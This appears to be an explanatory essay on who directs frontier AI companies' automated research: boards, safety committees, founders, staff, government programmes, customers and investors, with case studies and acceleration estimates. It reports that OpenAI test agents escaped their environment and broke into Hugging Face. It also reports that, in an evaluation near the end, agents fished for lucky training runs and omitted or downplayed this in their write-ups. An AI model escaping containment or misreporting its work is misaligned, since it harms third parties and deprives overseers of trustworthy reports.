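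### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has a nonprofit at the top. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with conditions. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. At the time of the change, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* adds that others can also remove directors, but only the Foundation can appoint their successors.

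This power is formally stronger than the trust's at Anthropic because it covers the whole board, but the Foundation's directors are mostly overseeing themselves. The Foundation's board has 11 members, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by advocates, counts only two who don't also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. It also means that nine of the 11 would have to judge, on the Foundation's behalf, a research strategy they had already approved as directors of the Group.

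The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. Both serve on the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The committee oversees safety in the development and release of models, and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. The conditions of the restructuring require the Group's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

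The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for things management could accept, and two cases are too few to tell.

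The committee can hold back a finished model, but it has no evident means of starting a line of research or moving compute from one line to another. The scope of its veto is also unclear. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Choosing a model design that people can't easily monitor is a research decision with obvious consequences for safety, so whether the committee can block it depends on a definition that only insiders know.

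A serious incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that the committee may be far from daily decisions. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. Employees made these decisions, and no public evidence shows that the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The committee later took on oversight of the investigation.

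The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Christiano's arrival in September should help somewhat. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he can probably question a technical claim that other directors would have to accept. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as overseeing risk management and wrote that developers have a lot of power to reduce risk on their own, including by slowing development.

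After the incident, OpenAI gave people much lower in the company more power to stop training runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors alert internal safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run immediately. This procedure may do more to contain a dangerous run than the committee's veto, since a part-time committee can't act within an hour. But stopping a run may take longer than the procedure specifies. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours.

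### Founder control at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls about 60% of the shareholder votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them. Their influence over Meta's research therefore depends largely on whether he wants their advice.

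SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is similar in that its founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, has significant voting power through a special class of shares. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and Musk can move money between those businesses and AI, which the head of an independent AI company can't do. This could help AI research one year and hurt it the next.

Google divides the roles more. Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held just over half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, but neither is chief executive. Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory and answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis knows the research best, but he has to bargain for compute with Pichai, who also has to find chips for Google's search engine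 and cloud customers.

Concentrated ownership can protect unprofitable research. A founder who can't be outvoted can spend years on safety, or on a problem with no obvious product, even if investors object, but can also cut safety research just as freely. Anthropic's structure depends less on a single person, since four founders have to agree and the trust picks most directors. But for research that doesn't reach the founders or the trust, the chief executive is in much the same position as at any other company.

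### Why a board may have little say

A board that can dismiss the chief executive may still not influence the research agenda. That depends on how disruptive a dismissal would be and how much the directors know.

Suppose that replacing the chief executive would cost a company 10% of its value, and that the directors care only about that value. They will then put up with any research agenda that costs the company less than 10%, even if they understand it perfectly. Suppose they can also delay a single programme, at a cost of 1% (both figures are made up). They will step in whenever a delay would prevent a loss of more than 1%. The smaller power gives them much more influence over the agenda because it costs less to use. This is a good reason to take OpenAI's safety committee seriously despite its limits.

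A decision-maker's discretion is the range of choices they could make without being removed, overruled or driven out of business. In this example, giving the board an easy way to delay programmes cuts the chief executive's discretion to about a tenth of what it was.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Several of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Directors who remember this are unlikely to threaten dismissal over the share of compute that goes to one research team.

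The law puts little pressure on directors to look more closely. Anthropic, OpenAI Group and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who thinks the company is researching the wrong things usually can't persuade a judge to overrule its choices. The rule protects directors who intervene in research as well as those who leave it to management, so a board is free to get involved but has little to fear from a lawsuit if it doesn't.

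There is an exception for boards that do no monitoring. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, Delaware's highest court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the risks most central to the business. For an AI company, these risks arguably include agents that break into other companies' computers. The duty could lead to directors receiving more safety reports, but it wouldn't require them to prefer one line of research to another.

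Those reports come mostly from management. A chief executive who wants the board to approve a plan chooses which results to present and which alternatives to mention, and so has the same advantage as anyone who drafts proposals. This selection needn't be dishonest, since directors who meet a few times a year couldn't absorb everything.

The people who measure risk inside the company also work for management. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, reorganising such a team could change what the safety committee learns without changing the committee's formal powers.

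### Researchers as a check

Researchers have been a more immediate limit on executives than boards have, because they have been so hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist's commentary from early 2025, repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The most sought-after received $5 million a year or more. Researchers had used this position to oppose military contracts, press for better whistleblower protection, and leave to found competitors, including Anthropic. According to the commentary, however, executives control the budgets for training models, and when employees resign in protest, others with similar ideas often take their place.

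Researchers can act as a check on executives or boards, depending on which they disagree with. At OpenAI in November 2023, staff showed great power, but they used it to protect the chief executive from the board.

The largest collective action by AI company staff was a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", released on 28 July 2026. Its signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a list of 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 signers were from OpenAI.

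An impressive number of people signed, but this was weak evidence that staff can restrain their own executives. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signers asked the government for help and did not demand that any company change its research. They explained that each company faces strong competitive pressure, which gives executives and staff a reason to want the same thing from the government. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic presents slowing down as something it will do only if the whole industry does.

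How a company treats employees who raise specific concerns is a better test of this check. Korbak and two co-authors write that their dismissal by OpenAI left former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking information about hard-to-monitor designs, and say that their contacts with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs. This is only their side of the dispute, and OpenAI could have had good grounds for dismissing them. Even so, if employees can't tell which conversations could get them fired, they will probably have fewer of them. Staff can also tell directors things that management hasn't, and the three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others.

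Automation threatens this check by making refusal to work less effective. If 50 of a company's 1,000 equally productive researchers resigned over a project, the company would lose 5% of its research labour and might need months to replace it. If agents did nine tenths of the research and the 1,000 people did the rest, the same resignations would remove only 0.5%, and the company might make up the loss the same day by running more agents. Fewer people would also see a project up close and be able to report that something was wrong.

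However, the people who supervise agents may gain influence. If our imaginary company kept only 100 of its 1,000 researchers and each supervised 1% of its agents, one resignation would leave 1% of its research unsupervised, compared with 0.1% before the cuts. If the agents still relied on that person to choose which problems to study, he or she would have considerably more bargaining power than an ordinary researcher had before.

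Automation could give each remaining researcher more influence for a while. How long that lasts depends on how easily they can be replaced. A researcher who leaves today takes a lot of knowledge with them, but agents keep logs that a successor could read or have another agent summarise. Agents can already choose experiments well when there is a clear score, so the supervising researchers' advantage would rest mainly on choosing problems. An executive can also find 100 people who agree with a plan more easily than 1,000. Automation could therefore weaken researchers as a check on executives even while each researcher has more influence, because there would be fewer of them, with fewer differences of opinion.

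Automation could also make boards stronger. Dismissing Altman in 2023 put OpenAI at such risk because most of the staff were ready to follow him out. If a company could keep running on agents after such a walkout, its board could dismiss a chief executive with less risk to the company, and the chief executive would have less discretion. This would help only at companies where board members don't owe their seats to the chief executive.

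Employees' formal rights may last longer than their bargaining power. The special shares for Anthropic's employees don't depend on how hard those employees are to replace, but management decides who the employees are by hiring and dismissing them.

### Who can start, stop and see a research programme

The five companies differ much more in who can stop a large research programme than in who can start one. Where the companies haven't described their arrangements, the table's entries are based on the formal powers above and ordinary corporate practice.

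| Company | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Executives and research leaders, within a strategy the board approves | Executives; the board; the trust only by replacing directors | Executives and the staff involved; the board through management; the trust through advance notice of some board actions |
| OpenAI | Executives and research leaders, within a strategy the board approves | Executives; the board; internal teams when an alert about a training run stays unresolved; the safety committee, on safety grounds | Executives and the staff involved; the board and the safety committee mostly through management |
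| Google | Leaders of Google DeepMind, with compute from Alphabet | Alphabet's executives and board; Page and Brin by replacing directors | Leaders of the laboratory in detail; Alphabet's board through management |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and the research leaders he appoints | Zuckerberg; the board only if he accepts its decision | Zuckerberg, as far as he asks; the board through management |
| SpaceX | Musk and the research leaders he appoints | Musk; the board, to the extent that his votes allow | Musk, as far as he asks; the board through management |

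Many employees could presumably start a smaller programme, such as one the size of Anthropic's $18,000 weak-to-strong project, without asking an executive. If it went well, they could ask for more compute, and the executive would first hear of the programme as a success. Stopping programmes may become easier too. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed Control Room, which the company describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Its effect on the balance of power will depend on whether directors and safety staff can use it, or only the executives who already run the research.

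## What governments, customers and investors decide

Outsiders can influence what a company researches by directing the work, paying for it or forbidding it. Directing the work means choosing the problem. Funding makes some problems more attractive, but the recipient still makes the final choice. A ban, such as a regulator blocking a model's release, rules something out without determining what the company does instead. Governments can do all three, while customers and investors mostly pay.

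Funding often changes a recipient's research agenda by less than the amount paid. Suppose a company plans to spend $20 million on drug discovery, and a government gives it $10 million for the same purpose. If the company then cuts its own spending on drug discovery to $10 million, it does no more of that research than it had planned and has $10 million to spend on something else. Funding changes the agenda most when the recipient wouldn't otherwise have done the work, or when it comes with something the recipient can't buy, such as access to a laboratory.

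### The Genesis Mission

The US government's main attempt to steer automated research is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), lets a few officials choose the broad topics. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields that included biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and begin expanding it with other agencies. Participating agencies must use the mission's shared platform for research that fits the list. The secretary updates the list every year, partly to match the administration's research priorities.

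Scientists still choose most of the questions within those topics. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and had selected 297 projects by October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes twelve of the larger projects, which share $159 million. One team will build a simulated copy of an experimental fusion machine. Another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train AI models on it, and a third will use several AI agents to map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

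The platform may have more influence than the grants. It is meant to combine government supercomputers, AI agents, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. An agent can test an idea about software by running a program, but testing an idea about fusion or a new material eventually requires measurements. The order describes the federal collection of scientific datasets as the world's largest. Officials could make whole fields easier or harder to work on, at little cost, by choosing which of those datasets and laboratories to open to automated researchers first. The order also requires the department to vet everyone who seeks access.

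Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Much of this isn't new money for science. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Genesis may therefore do more to move research towards projects that use AI than to increase the amount of research.

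Whether Genesis is taking money from other research is disputed. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget. That alone doesn't establish that the money went to Genesis. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the energy official who runs the mission, rejects reports that his own office is diverting research funds to it.

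Congress has limited the Genesis Mission more than anyone else. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In early December 2026, the mission had a platform and hundreds of projects but no settled budget for 2027. The temporary measure funding the department was due to expire on 11 December.

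Companies have filled part of the gap. Eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about five times the Senate's figure, although the credits presumably cost the companies less than their stated value. *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) explains that companies contribute in the hope of later revenue. Large teams applying for one round of grants had to include an industry partner, which gave companies some say over which proposals were submitted.

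So influence runs in both directions, but the government influences universities and national laboratories much more than frontier AI companies. The $5 billion is less than 1% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Genesis can change what a fusion scientist does with AI agents, but it gives OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to change what their own agents study.

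### Buying and commandeering

Governments also influence AI companies as customers. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business.

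On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and some early court rulings favored the company while others favored the government.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about uses of a finished model, and the Pentagon seems to have wanted those uses more than it wanted new research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon also weakened Anthropic's position, because a supplier's refusal matters less when the customer can go to a rival.

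Emergency powers could give governments more control over research. It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to retrain a model or assign its agents to a particular problem. But even the ordinary use of the act, which is to put government orders ahead of others, would affect research if an order needed a lot of compute, because the company would have to take chips from other customers or from its own experiments.

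### A state with its own automated researchers

A government that could redirect automated research at will might be more dangerous than a company with the same power, because it also has police, courts and an army. The Genesis order already concentrates some authority. It allows a political appointee to run the mission day to day, and the annual progress report goes to the president.

A separate White House proposal would go further by letting political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which research grants to fund. It drew nearly 500,000 public comments, according to *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026). Kratsios defends the change by arguing that too few grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas, and says that NSF awards will still depend on merit. He may be right that reviewers are too cautious, but the rule would take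 away their power to turn down a politically convenient project because it is bad science.

If agents on a government platform did the research, scientists' refusal to take part would have less effect, as it could inside companies. *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, from the security think tank BISI, raises the possibility that research capacity will become more centralised and that smaller institutions will get worse access.

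Genesis is far from this. Its projects started as scientists' proposals, universities and companies lead many of them, and Congress has refused much of the money. *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (Alder, 2026) reports that Democrats on the House science committee plan closer oversight of research cuts. Still, if the Times is right about the $1.4 billion, an administration can sometimes redirect research just by not spending what Congress approved.

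### What customers can choose

A business or university that pays for AI agents decides which tasks to give them, but the supplier sets the terms and prices and chooses which models to offer. The terms can rule out whole lines of research. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have long barred customers from using their models to develop competing ones.

Suppliers also decide who gets their strongest models. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it.

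There is a good reason for this, since a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a weapon. But it means Anthropic's staff decide which laboratories can use its best model for some of the most sensitive research. A university group that Anthropic turned down would have to use Fable, go to another supplier, or run a weaker model that anyone can download.

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy might prevent a lot of misuse, but it would also mean that only the company itself could choose what its most capable automated researchers work on.

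### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Two mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's products were planning to publish closely related work shortly afterward.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official statement of the problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. Versions C and D allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

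Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were pursuing the outside-force approach as a personal project. The anonymous essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) notes that Buckmaster credits the underlying ideas to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In August they proved that a breakdown can happen in the Euler equations, a simpler case in which the fluid has no internal friction. They checked the proof by computer and then began writing a version people could read.

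OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The researchers had a new internal model much stronger than anything on sale, and they set agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

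Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. Staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started, and a computer check took another 17 hours. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September.

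Buckmaster made his complaint public at about the same time. The two accounts agree on most of the dates but differ on what they mean.

| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| What started the effort? | News of the pair's progress reached OpenAI | A rumour that OpenAI later traced to the pair, and a much stronger model |
| Why did the agents use an outside force? | OpenAI turned to this approach after hearing of the pair's work | Different groups of agents tried all four versions |
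| How much did people guide the agents? | A whole team was involved, and OpenAI was at first vague about this | Staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and shared ideas among groups |
| Did the pair's data help? | He doesn't know, and says OpenAI didn't answer his question about training | Nobody looked at it, but anonymised usage data could have improved the models, though this is unlikely |

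Some evidence supports OpenAI. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model solved the Euler problem by completely different means from the pair's, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs, according to Scientific American. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that there is no proof the model was trained on the pair's private work. OpenAI later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months, Live Science reported. Buckmaster dates the Euler result to 15 August, so this period would include the drafts that mattered most. But outsiders can't check the claim, because only OpenAI can see what went into its model.

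OpenAI says the rumour helped to start the effort, so it mattered even if no data leaked. Learning that somebody has solved a hard problem is valuable because it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth a lot of compute. Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, two days before the agents finished, to say that the pair would soon publish work in the area. He says the reply offered computing power and asked for details so that they could avoid competing.

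Few customers could have matched the effort. The agents used 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) across all the problems, which would have cost about $22.5 million at the rates OpenAI charged for its best public model, according to 凤凰网's *AI攻克数学难题，纽约大学教授质疑OpenAI“截胡”其研究成果* (2026), a Chinese news report. Navier–Stokes took 130 billion of those tokens, which would come to almost $10 million, or nearly ten times the prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the actual cost in the "millions of dollars". Even a customer with $10 million couldn't have bought the same thing, because the model wasn't for sale.

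A supplier that also does research therefore has several advantages over its customers. It gets the best model first, it can move thousands of agents to a new problem within days, and it stores its customers' unpublished work. OpenAI may have handled that work properly, but its customers cannot verify this. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September that criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking results and giving credit (Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

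Customers may keep using an AI tool even if they distrust its supplier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a mathematician has a 30% chance of solving a problem without the tool and a 60% chance with it, but using it adds a risk, q, that the supplier solves the problem first. The mathematician's chance of being first with the tool is 0.6(1 − q), which is above 0.3 as long as q is below one half, so the tool is worth using even if the risk is 40%. A supplier could therefore compete with its customers quite aggressively before many of them left.

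The customers in this case got another chance. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the fluid can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. An enormous amount of compute had let OpenAI overtake them on one version of the problem, but it didn't prevent them from contributing further. They are unusual customers, though, since both are expert mathematicians and one works at a frontier AI company.

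### What investors pay for

Investors rarely choose research problems. They influence the agenda mostly through how much revenue they expect and how soon. For example, if Anthropic spread its $800 billion of compute commitments evenly over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year before paying any staff. A company in that position can afford some research with no obvious product, but most of its work has to lead to sales fairly soon. It also can't rent chips to customers while it is using them for research.

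Research in other industries follows the size of the market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, 2004) used changes in the age of the American population to predict which types of drug would gain customers. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by roughly 4%. AI companies may respond less strongly to market size, because one general model serves many markets. But they still choose which skills to train and test, and coding is an obvious choice because businesses pay well for it and can easily check the results.

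Demand supports some safety research too. Businesses will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files or invent facts. They have less reason to pay for research that protects people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack someone else commits using the same model. A company that followed demand closely would therefore do a lot of work on reliability and too little on preventing harm to outsiders.

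Some research earns attention instead of revenue. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. The announcement was presumably also good advertising for its next model. If so, commercial pressure can lead companies to work on famous problems as well as profitable ones.

Selling shares to the public could strengthen these pressures. Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared American technology companies that went public with others that applied but then withdrew. He used stock market swings shortly after each application to isolate the effect of listing, because they affected whether a company went ahead but probably not the quality of its research. Going public left the number of patents about the same but cut their novelty by around 40%, as measured by how often later patents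 cited them. Many of the best inventors left, and the companies bought more inventions from outside.

That study covers companies that applied between 1985 and 2003, and few of them resembled a frontier AI company. Public shareholders won't be able to outvote Anthropic's founders, which should protect unprofitable research if the founders want it. The founders would still have reason to care about the share price, because it affects how cheaply the company can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth. For now, investors and executives seem to want much the same research. Buyers of Anthropic's shares will be paying for a business that plans to have AI systems build their successors, so they are more likely to object to that work slowing down than to it speeding up.

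## Does choosing the agenda control the pace and order of technology?

Imagine that a company's chief executive could choose everything its automated researchers work on, without interference from directors, staff, governments or customers. She would control a lot of research, but she might still have little say over how fast technologies arrive or in what order. The argument that she would control both has five premises:

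1. Automated researchers supply most research effort.
2. A few organisations hold most of the automated researchers.
3. Those organisations can move them from one field to another.
4. The effort that goes into a technology determines when it arrives.
5. The people in charge have discretion, so they could pick a different agenda and keep their positions.

If the executive's company held only 5% of the world's automated researchers, a technology she ignored would still come from somewhere else, a little later. If only one agenda would keep her company in business, competition would leave her with effectively no choice. Each premise can also be partly true. The evidence is much better for AI research than for drugs, batteries or anything else that people have to build and test physically.

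### How much of the research AI does

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

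The main published measurement is an index of benchmark performance, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Since Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence, outsiders have to take METR's judgment partly on trust.

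*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, so AI's share of total progress is smaller. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI accounts for 0.8 of the current 2, or 40% of the progress. The premise, however, concerns the effort that goes into research rather than the progress that results. Labour is only one input, so doubling progress by adding labour alone takes much more than twice as much labour.

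Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour has grown. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, infers that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine.

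Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If the factor is ten, AI supplies about nine tenths of the company's effective research labour, though Cotra calls the number very uncertain.

It also depends on what happened to the compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to run more experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula for software progress in AI that Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

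progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and compute means only the R&D compute used to run experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, and doubling compute alone by about 1.37. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company responds by doubling its experiments, labour therefore accounts for roughly 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

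Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. This fits one Anthropic researcher's description of being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The estimate assumes that Anthropic could add compute at a steady price, which is its weak point. If extra compute became about 2.5 times as expensive with every doubling, the company would add less of it and AI's share would return to 80%.

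METR may also have deliberately credited AI with the extra experiments, since they would have been little use without AI to design and run them. In that case the two sides mostly disagree about how much to credit to AI.

The premise about effort holds under either account if algorithms are improving about 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute stayed at its old level, Greenblatt's formula implies 5.3 times as much effective labour, of which AI supplies 81%. If compute grew in step with labour, the speedup requires only 2.5 times as much labour, of which AI supplies 60%. The premise fails if the acceleration is small. For example, if algorithms are improving only 1.5 times as fast and compute grew in step with labour, AI supplies a third.

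More direct measurements are scarce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

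METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measures speed-up without counting code. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment used a single task and compared two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger.

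Gains on one task can also be much larger than gains in research as a whole. In Anthropic's own test of speeding up training code, its models made the code about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. METR estimates only a doubling of the company's overall progress.

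### Whether agents can find new methods

Automated researchers could supply most of the labour and still depend on people for the most important ideas. Epoch AI tested this with an evaluation called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a technique for improving a model in the later stages of its training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had never seen the SDPO paper.

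Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. An executive who relied on those write-ups could have moved compute to a method that didn't work.

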